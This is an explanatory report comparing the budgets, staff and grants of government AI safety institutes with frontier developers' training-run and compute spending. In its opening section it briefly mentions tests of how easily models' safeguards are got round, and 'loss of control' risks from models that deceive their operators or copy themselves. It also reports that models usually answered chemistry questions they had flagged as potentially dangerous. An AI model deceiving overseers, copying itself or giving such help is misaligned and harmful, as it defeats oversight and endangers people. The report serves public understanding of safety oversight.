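# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with frontier developers' training costs, pay and safety teams

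## What do AI safety institutes do, and why compare their budgets with developers' costs?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, Canada followed a year later, and several other countries have since set up similar bodies. A handful of private companies build the models, at great cost. People who ask whether governments can monitor those companies in an informed way often start by comparing an institute's budget with a company's spending, but the two sums pay for different things over different periods.

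Amounts appear in their original currency first, then in US dollars at fixed, rounded rates of $1.33 to the pound and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar. Fixed rates keep exchange-rate changes from looking like budget changes.

### What the institutes do

The institutes' best-known work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its public release. The developer gives the institute's staff access to the model, and they run evaluations, which are sets of questions and tasks that show what the model can do and how it behaves. They might check whether it would help a novice work towards a chemical weapon, or how much effort it takes to get round its safeguards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, named four areas for the first tests: capabilities that would help someone do deliberate harm; effects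 on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control, which covers models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. It also stated that the institute would not certify any model as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

One recent example of an evaluation is DualChem, a chemistry test that the US institute developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale published it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and a chemist could use the answers to many of them for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question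 as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen them in training can score well without being more capable. The government chose the subject, and Scale provided the capacity to build the test. Under this kind of joint research agreement, a US federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so the institute's budget does not include Scale's share of the work.

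The UK government acknowledged at the outset that tests may miss some of what a model can do, or fail to show that a safeguard works. So the institutes also do research, partly to improve the tests and partly to find remedies. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works on preventing misuse, making models behave as their makers intend, and keeping control of models that do not. It also offers more than £15 million ($20 million) in grants to outside researchers and gives away some of its testing software.

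Institutes also advise governments, though this work is less visible. UK AISI briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries on what new models can do. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In 2023 the institute became the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The last task is standards, meaning agreed methods for measuring and securing AI systems. The AI Security Institute's account of its first year lists work on global standards with other governments and companies as one of its three main activities. Standards matter even more to the American body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical measurement. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence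 (CAISSI)* also lists several jobs that have little to do with checking American models before release. The center assesses foreign systems (including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download), tracks international competition, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

An institute pays for all of this from one budget, so dividing its annual funding by the number of models it tests overstates the cost per test, sometimes greatly.

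### From a taskforce to the present institutes

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different purpose. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million ($133 million) for the taskforce in April 2023. A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on massive amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, and ministers hoped the country would develop its own capabilities in the technology. Safety was part of the plan, largely because the public would not adopt systems it did not trust.

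The body's emphasis soon shifted towards safety. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name they said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. In November, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute took on the research and testing, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the search for public-sector uses and the work of strengthening Britain's own AI capability.

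The £100 million is a poor guide to what Britain set aside for testing, because ministers announced it before the institute existed, for purposes that the institute only partly took on. But by November the UK government was citing the whole sum as evidence that it spent more on AI safety than any other country.

Kamala Harris, then US Vice-President, announced the US institute in a speech at the same summit on 1 November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. President Biden directed its creation to help the Commerce Department carry out its duties under his executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

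Both bodies have changed their names since, the American one twice. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that its work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is mostly right, but the same announcement took bias and freedom of speech off the agenda, and bias had been among the subjects for testing in 2023. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in the department would deal with those matters. The institute kept its interest in loss of control, and Kyle warned in his letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

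On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the center stayed in NIST and kept evaluating models, with instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

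The second change probably followed from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the legal definition stayed the same. Within two weeks, news agencies were referring to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on NIST's page are almost identical in wording to those of June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI", so evidence about CAISI also applies to CAISSI.

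Its management is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials out of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

Canada's innovation department leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which also goes by the initials CAISI, so searches can confuse it with the American body. The Canadian and American governments each had a CAISI from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. This report uses CAISSI only for the American body, under all three of its names.

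### The companies and their training runs

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a letter, whereas older systems did one job each. "Frontier" has no precise definition. In 2023 the UK government called the term contested and used it to mean the cutting edge of the technology, so the list of frontier developers changes as the technology advances.

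A model starts out as billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months putting examples through the model and correcting the numbers a little each time, until its outputs are useful. The final training run produces the model a company releases. Before that, the company runs many experiments and trains some complete models that it never releases. Two cost figures for the same model can therefore be very different and both correct, if one covers only the final run and the other includes the earlier work.

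### Four comparisons

In the founding document for its AI safety institute, the UK government argued for public testing because outsiders could not check companies' results. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard. If outside checking is needed, outsiders must have the means to do it, and four comparisons give a rough indication of whether they do.

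The most common comparison sets an institute's annual budget against the cost of one training run. Public scrutiny can look like an afterthought if a company spends more on making one model than a government spends in a year on examining all developers' models. But the ratio does not establish whether the tests are adequate, because testing a model does not repeat the work of training it, and most tests need only a small fraction of the computing used for training. The periods also differ, since a budget recurs every year and a training run happens once.

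Some people prefer to compare an institute's budget with a developer's total spending. That total includes experiments, staff and data centres, so it better indicates how fast the company can produce new models for the institute to examine. But it also includes the cost of serving customers, which has little to do with how hard a model is to test. Comparing the budget with a single company's spending also makes the institute look better resourced than it is, because it has to monitor several companies at once.

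Comparisons of pay matter for recruitment because the people who know best how to probe a frontier model are often people frontier developers want to hire. A government that cannot compete for them may be unable to fill posts it has the money for. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as pay, because a company may offer shares on top of a salary and a government department cannot.

The last comparison is between the number of technical staff at an institute and the size of a developer's in-house safety team, meaning the employees who work mainly on alignment (making models behave as intended), testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or related research. This is the closest of the four to a like-for-like comparison, because the two groups do similar work and people move between them. It is also directly relevant to whether outsiders could check a company's safety claims in any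 depth. However, companies define "safety" differently, and a broad definition can double the reported size of the same team.

All four concern resources. They have nothing to say about access to models, which the institutes obtain by agreement and not by legal right.

### How governments report the money

Public money passes through several stages before anyone spends it, and journalists may quote a figure from any of them. In the United States, the President first sends Congress a request. Congress may pass an authorisation, which permits it to provide a certain sum later. The money arrives only with an appropriation, the law that supplies funds for a particular year, so a bill that "authorises" a large sum for an institute may not give it any money.

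In Britain the Treasury agrees budgets with departments several years ahead, and Parliament approves the money each year. A public body's outturn is what its accounts show it spent in the year. Outturn can fall well short of budget, especially in a young organisation that has not yet filled its posts.

Both of the main institutes are units inside larger bodies, so the published figures are usually allocations, the share that a parent organisation passes on, rather than actual spending. Two examples are the £66 million ($88 million) per financial year on the AI Security Institute's website and the $10 million a year that ABC News gives for CAISSI.

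Support in kind also makes budgets harder to compare. UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion ($2 billion), many times its annual funding of £66 million, so it doesn't have to buy all its computing out of that funding. The cost of the programmes shouldn't be added to the institute's budget, however, because other researchers use the machines too.

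Governments often announce funding as a total for several years, which has to be divided before it can be compared with an annual figure. Canada's institute began with C$50 million ($36 million) over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) and its *Question Period Note*. That is an average of C$10 million ($7.2 million) a year, though new programmes tend to spend less at first. A reference to "CAISI" and "10 million dollars a year" could mean either the Canadian institute or its US counterpart.

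Promises for later years are less firm than any of these figures. In 2023 the UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The financial years also differ, because the British and Canadian ones begin in April and the American one begins the previous October.

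## How much do the safety institutes spend, and how many people do they employ?

UK AISI had a budget of £66 million ($88 million) for the financial year that ended in March 2026, and it has more than 100 technical staff. The US institute, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year and probably has a few dozen staff at most. The Canadian and Australian institutes have smaller budgets than CAISI.

The British budgets in the table are from the research spending plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which ran the institute until July 2026. The staff figure is from DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the extra £120 million is from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). NIST, the American center's parent agency, requested $27 million for it in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget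 Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the same request as $28 million. The Australian total is from *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), converted at $0.66 per Australian dollar. None of the amounts is a record of actual spending.

| Institute | Period | Amount | Per year, in US dollars | Kind of figure | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025–26 | £66 million | $88 million | Budget | Over 100 technical, plus others |
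| UK AISI | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | $80 million | Planned budget | – |
| UK AISI | Not stated | £120 million extra | Unknown | Announcement | – |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Appropriation | No separate count from NIST |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | $27 million or $28 million | Request | 34 new posts |
| Canada | Five years | C$50 million | $7.2 million | Announced total | – |
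| Australia | Four years | A$30 million | $5 million | Announced total | – |

### Britain's £60 million a year

The usual figure for UK AISI, £66 million a year, is right for 2025–26, but DSIT planned £60 million ($80 million) for each of the four years from April 2026 to March 2030, or £240 million ($319 million) in total. UK AISI was still quoting £66 million in June 2026.

The £240 million dates from the Spending Review of June 2025, when the Treasury set departments' budgets for the following years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* listed it as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing AI in Britain. The government announced the same £240 million again when it later confirmed its research budgets, so adding the announcements together would double-count it.

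DSIT said in a footnote that the money was to maintain the institute's current operations. It gave no reason for the £6 million drop after 2025–26, and because the budget then stays at £60 million in cash terms, inflation will reduce what it buys. Some of DSIT's other bodies did much better. The annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. UK AISI was due to get about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the four years.

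The £100 million of 2023 was for the earlier taskforce, so it doesn't belong in this series.

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a larger figure, describing the institute as backed by £360 million ($479 million) of government money. It compared the institute's funding with the roughly $10 million that the American center would receive "this year", but did not say what period the £360 million covered. Readers who take both sums as annual will think the British institute has nearly fifty times as much money.

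The £360 million is almost certainly a total for several years, since it is six times the planned annual budget. It may cover everything from the institute's founding to 2030. The £66 million for 2025–26 and the £240 million for the next four years add up to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the period before April 2025. That would be a believable amount for a new organisation that was still hiring, but it is a guess. The £240 million and the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October also add up to £360 million, but this is probably a coincidence, because the article came out five months before that announcement.

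### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, a few days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million ($160 million) for the institute. The money is for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, and neither did news reports such as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

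The £120 million is probably a total rather than an annual amount, because the Treasury specified "per year" when it promised £10 million for research on how AI will affect jobs in the same announcement. If the £120 million covers the four years to March 2030, and the £60 million a year continues alongside it, the institute will have an average of £90 million ($120 million) a year. If the money starts in April 2027 and runs for three years, the annual budget will be £100 million ($133 million). Over a shorter period, the budget would be larger but then fall sharply.

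The institute would grow by at least half under either assumption, but a year earlier the government had planned only to keep it at its existing size.

The same package included other money for AI-related security, which does not go to the institute. The largest item was £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support that lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Another £60 million was for national cyber defence, and £70 million was for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Together with UK AISI's £120 million, these items bring the package's spending on AI risk to £415 million ($552 million). Only the £120 million, a little under 30% of the total, pays for UK AISI's testing and research.

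### A new parent department, and no clear outturn

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, moved to a new business department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, objected that such a reorganisation takes about a year, long enough for three generations of frontier models. He wanted reassurance that the institute could maintain its momentum. Ruth Anderson, who answered for the government, confirmed that UK Research and Innovation would keep its £9.22 billion budget, but Computer Weekly reported no similar commitment about the institute's £60 million.

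Some evidence suggests that the institute was in good shape after the move. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) already reflected the new arrangement and also named Leung a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Treasury's £120 million followed a month later. Neither fact rules out delays in hiring or contracts during the transition.

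The best figure for UK AISI's spending in 2025–26 is the planned £66 million, because its actual spending is hard to establish. DSIT's accounts for that year cover the whole department, with separate financial information for arm's-length bodies, which the department funds but does not run directly. UK AISI was instead a directorate inside the department.

Actual spending could have differed considerably from the plan. DSIT said its figures were a guide and might not match final spending, and it kept the freedom to move money between years and take it from programmes that underspent. The change of department will also make the institute's spending harder to track from one year's accounts to the next.

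### The American center's $10 million

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The New York Times and ABC News both use that amount. In its budget submission, NIST put the center's existing funding at $11 million. It did not explain the extra $1 million, which is too small to affect any of the comparisons much.

NIST has a single budget line for AI, which came to $56 million in fiscal 2026. About $45 million of that was for AI work outside the center, including guidelines, benchmarks and standards. Counting the whole line as the center's budget is a more serious mistake, because it makes the center look about five times as well funded as it is.

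For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for a large increase. NIST planned to spend about $11 million of the new money on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It was the only programme increase in a budget request that would have cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut was to one-off projects that Congress had added the year before, but quantum research, biotechnology and cybersecurity would also have lost money.

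The two versions of the request, $27 million and $28 million, differ because they start from different baselines. In its submission, NIST first raised the $56 million for AI to $56.9 million to allow for inflation, then added $16.1 million. Gates and Szakal calculated a $17 million increase from the original $56 million and attributed all of it to the center. NIST's total for AI is $73 million in both versions.

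With the increase, NIST's target is for the center to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. These targets look doubtful now that the center has stopped publishing its research.

By June 2026 the House had drawn up its version of the 2027 budget, with $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes against the $729 million requested. The Senate had not yet produced its version, and the two chambers still had to negotiate. Gates and Szakal did not break down the House figure, so CAISI's share is unclear. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but in November ABC News still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year. The center was probably still working on its old budget. Other bills would authorise more money for it.

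NIST publishes how much money it commits, which is close to what it spends, but only for its AI work as a whole. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave it $51 million for AI, and it committed only $38 million, or about three quarters, to salaries, contracts and other costs. It expected to commit $70 million in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, because it could carry unspent money forward. CAISI may therefore spend noticeably more or less in a given year than Congress provides for that year.

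### Is the American budget one-eighth of the British?

The best-known comparison of the two institutes comes from a November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, which put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That matches the £60 million ($80 million) planned for 2026–27. The $10 million is closer to a ninth of the previous year's £66 million. NIST gives the American figure as $11 million, which is about a seventh of the 2026–27 British plan.

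The ratio between the two budgets could change quickly. If Congress granted the full request and UK AISI's budget stayed at £60 million, CAISI would have about a third as much as UK AISI. If Congress granted no increase and the Treasury's new money added £30 million a year to UK AISI's budget, CAISI would have a twelfth as much.

### Other countries

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$30 million ($20 million) over four years, an average of A$7.5 million ($5 million) a year. Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament, argues that this is far too little and wants A$100 million a year. She says the British institute gets 16 times as much, which is correct if she was comparing four-year totals, because Britain's £240 million is A$480 million at roughly two Australian dollars to the pound. Canada's average of C$10 million ($7.2 million) a year is a little higher than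 Australia's and not far below CAISSI's current budget.

Japan and Singapore also have safety institutes, but both are parts of larger organisations, and their costs are hard to separate from their hosts' costs. The European Union's AI Office is hard to compare with the institutes because its staff and budget cover enforcement of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models as well as research and testing.

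### Grants and in-house work

Some of an institute's budget goes to outside researchers, and that money does not directly increase how many models its own staff can test. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding but does not state the period it covers.

At least two programmes give out grants. The institute runs the Challenge Fund, a £5 million ($6.7 million) programme for AI security research that the UK government opened in March 2025. It pays up to £200,000 ($266,000) per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. The UK government also offered grants of up to £1 million ($1.3 million) through the Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping AI systems safe and controllable. An international group of funders backs the Alignment Project, so some of the money the institute counts as grants may come from outside its own budget.

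Grants are a fairly small part of UK AISI's spending, unless their true total is well above £15 million. Even if the institute had paid all £15 million in one year, more than three quarters of that year's £66 million budget would have been left for its own work. Spread over the four years to March 2030, £15 million would be about 6% of the planned £240 million.

There is no similar figure for CAISI's existing budget, but NIST itemised the $16.1 million increase it requested. Pay and benefits for new staff would take $5.1 million, a little under a third. Another $3 million would go on research and development contracts, in which NIST pays an outside organisation for specific work, and $0.8 million on grants. Most of the rest would go on other services, communications and equipment.

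### Staff

UK AISI grew to over 100 technical staff during 2025–26, according to DSIT. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees. The newspaper was probably counting only technical staff, because the institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The full headcount must be higher, perhaps considerably.

The £66 million budget is about £660,000 ($878,000) for each of 100 technical staff. Employees other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 ($193,000), so salaries for 100 people at that maximum would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover the other teams, pensions and taxes, contractors, equipment and grants, so dividing the budget by average pay would greatly overestimate how many people the institute could employ.

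There is only indirect evidence of CAISI's headcount. NIST counted 82 full-time-equivalent staff (two half-time workers count as one) across all its AI work in fiscal 2026, without listing the center's staff separately. That work cost about $680,000 per full-time equivalent, and at the same rate $11 million would support about 16 people. This estimate is crude, and the center could have twice as many if it spends less than the rest of NIST on contracts and equipment. The Associated Press described the center as tiny in November and reported that it had lost staff, but gave no number.

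The 2027 request includes 34 new posts for the center. Of these, 29 are technical, including research scientists, evaluation specialists and two experts in offensive cyber operations. Because some people would join partway through the year, NIST budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in 2027. If the center now has 16 to 32 people, filling every new post would give it 50 to 66, well below the number of technical staff at UK AISI.

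## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and how do the budgets compare?

UK AISI's £66 million ($88 million) budget for 2025–26 would pay for roughly half of a large training run, if the run went efficiently and the developer rented its chips cheaply. It would cover Anthropic's computing bill for about 19 hours. CAISSI's $10 million would pay for about 6% of the same run, or cover about two hours of Anthropic's bill. The two comparisons give such different results because the first counts only one training run, while the second counts all of Anthropic's computing.

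### How outsiders estimate the cost of a run

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders begin their estimates with the amount of arithmetic it took, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a frontier run takes something like 10^26 of them, or a hundred trillion trillion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

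Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, keeps a database of FLOP estimates for well-known models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted such estimates into dollars with one formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the most FLOP a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Multiplying the two by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the rental price per chip-hour gives the cost.

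Denain and Wu use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, which is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 80 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 50,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $160 million. At 25% utilisation, the same run takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million.

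### What changes the result

Of the inputs, only the peak speed is known with much precision. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in the main stage of training is between 15% and 35%, and that a chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3. They drew 50,000 random combinations of values and looked at the spread of the results. The table applies some of their values to a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumptions | Cost of the run |
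|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour | $160 million |
| 25% utilisation, $2 | $225 million |
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 | $120 million |
| 15% utilisation, $3 | $560 million |
| 35% utilisation, $2, less precise numbers | $105 million |
| Half the FLOP at 35% and half at 10%, $2 | $360 million |
| Half the FLOP at 35% and half at 5%, $2 | $640 million |

"Less precise numbers" are numbers stored in 8 bits of memory instead of 16, which lets a chip work faster. Denain and Wu use a peak chip speed about 50% higher for the one model in their sample whose developer trained it that way.

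The last two rows allow for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. Most of the work is generating the attempts, a fragment of a word at a time, and the chips sit idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5% to 20% for this stage in the body of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix describing their simulation. The difference has a large effect on the estimated cost. If half of the FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 1% utilisation, the run would cost $2.9 billion. Developers rarely disclose how they divide the FLOP between the stages, and this split is now probably the largest uncertainty in such estimates.

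The $160 million in the worked example is therefore near the low end. A leading American developer might do better than 35% in the main stage, because the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, the version sold elsewhere. Denain and Wu chose a low range partly for that reason.

The rental price depends on the contract as well as the chip. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that rented chips in a hurry could easily pay well over $2 an hour.

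### From GPT-4 to the runs of 2026

Many developers own their chips, so a rental price can overstate what they pay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore amortised the hardware, counting only the value it loses during a training run. They estimated what the chips, servers and network cables cost to buy, and assumed this hardware lost about 28% of its value each year, the rate at which newer chips were making older ones obsolete. They then added the cost of electricity. Under this method, the hardware cost of a run that uses a cluster of chips for three months is about 8% of what the cluster was worth at the start.

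The amortised cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was $40 million. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as amortised estimates.

A public budget can look larger or smaller than a model's training cost depending on which of these methods is used. UK AISI's £66 million is more than twice GPT-4's amortised cost but about a ninth of the purchase price of the hardware. The purchase price is the right figure for judging whether a newcomer could afford to enter the business, but it overstates the cost of a single run because a company uses the cluster for many runs.

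Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. They calculated that if this growth continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They also cited a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

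With a few weeks left, the forecast looks likely to be too high for the models whose training costs outsiders can estimate. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date, amortised and in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to about 18 times GPT-4's cost. A tenfold rise over that time means costs doubled each year, which is still within the plausible range. However, the database covers only some models and could be missing a costlier run.

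The newest evidence is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Many of the models took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on social media and confirmed that the count included reinforcement learning.

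The worked example is therefore a rough upper limit on the FLOP used to train most recent Claude models, but not on their cost, because utilisation could be much lower than 35%. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so developers get more from each FLOP. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

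"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most for safety. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's wording is consistent with its largest models having used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $480 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. For Anthropic's next, larger model, whose training has been put off until January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or $2.4 billion on the same assumptions. These are an outsider's guesses, and newer chips should lower the price per FLOP. But if the guesses are roughly right, the billion-dollar training run will arrive only a little later than Cottier and colleagues predicted.

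### The spending behind the final run

Developers spend far more on earlier experiments, unreleased models and generating synthetic training data, taken together, than on the final training run. Development compute is the total for all of this work, including final runs.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took only 9.6% of this, a little under $500 million. They then checked whether the same pattern held at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each company, they compared roughly a year of that spending with the estimated cost of the models released a quarter later, because companies spend the money some months before a model appears. Final runs took 22.6%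 of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

These estimates are very uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One of its video models, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo family the company's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs. Still, all three companies spent most of their development compute on something other than final runs, even though they differ greatly in size and span two countries.

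Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, while OpenAI's 2024 figures imply about ten times. Part of the difference is that they were estimating the cost of a single model, whereas Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research. Multiplying the cost of one run by ten to get "the true cost of the model" therefore attributes to that model research that will also benefit later ones.

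Anthropic now spends far more than any of these amounts. Its compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The same article puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at 3x per year. Anthropic's third-quarter bill equalled 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), which cites the company's filing. This puts the second-quarter bill at about $5.5 billion, so the bill nearly doubled in three months. Some of the increase came from higher prices rather than more computing, because Anthropic bought much of the new capacity at short notice.

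The $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic has published only a partial breakdown. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If two thirds of the third quarter's spending went to development, development spending would run at about $27 billion a year. The two-thirds share is a rough assumption, because revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters and serving customers may have taken up a larger share of the chips.

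Ten final training runs at $225 million each would take only about 8% of the $27 billion a year. Anthropic's final runs may therefore take an even smaller share than OpenAI's did in 2024, although expensive reinforcement learning could raise it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three regular public measures, one of which is how the company allocates its computing. If Anthropic keeps reporting this allocation, and if the outside evaluators it has promised to admit can check the numbers, estimates like the one above will no longer be needed, at least for Anthropic.

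### The budgets against the costs

The table compares each institute's annual budget with several measures of developers' spending. Where the developer's figure is annual, the table also shows how long the company would take to spend the institute's annual budget. Anthropic's third-quarter figures are multiplied by four to make them annual.

| What the budget is compared with | Amount | UK AISI, £66 million ($88 million) | CAISSI, $10 million |
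|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final run, amortised | $40 million | 220% | 25% |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation | $160 million | 55% | 6% |
| The same run at 25% | $225 million | 39% | 4% |
| The same run, half of it reinforcement learning at 10% | $360 million | 24% | 3% |
| Z.ai's development compute, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 41% | 5% |
| Anthropic's development compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 2.1%, or 8 days | 0.2%, or 21 hours |
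| OpenAI's development compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 1.8%, or 6 days | 0.2%, or 18 hours |
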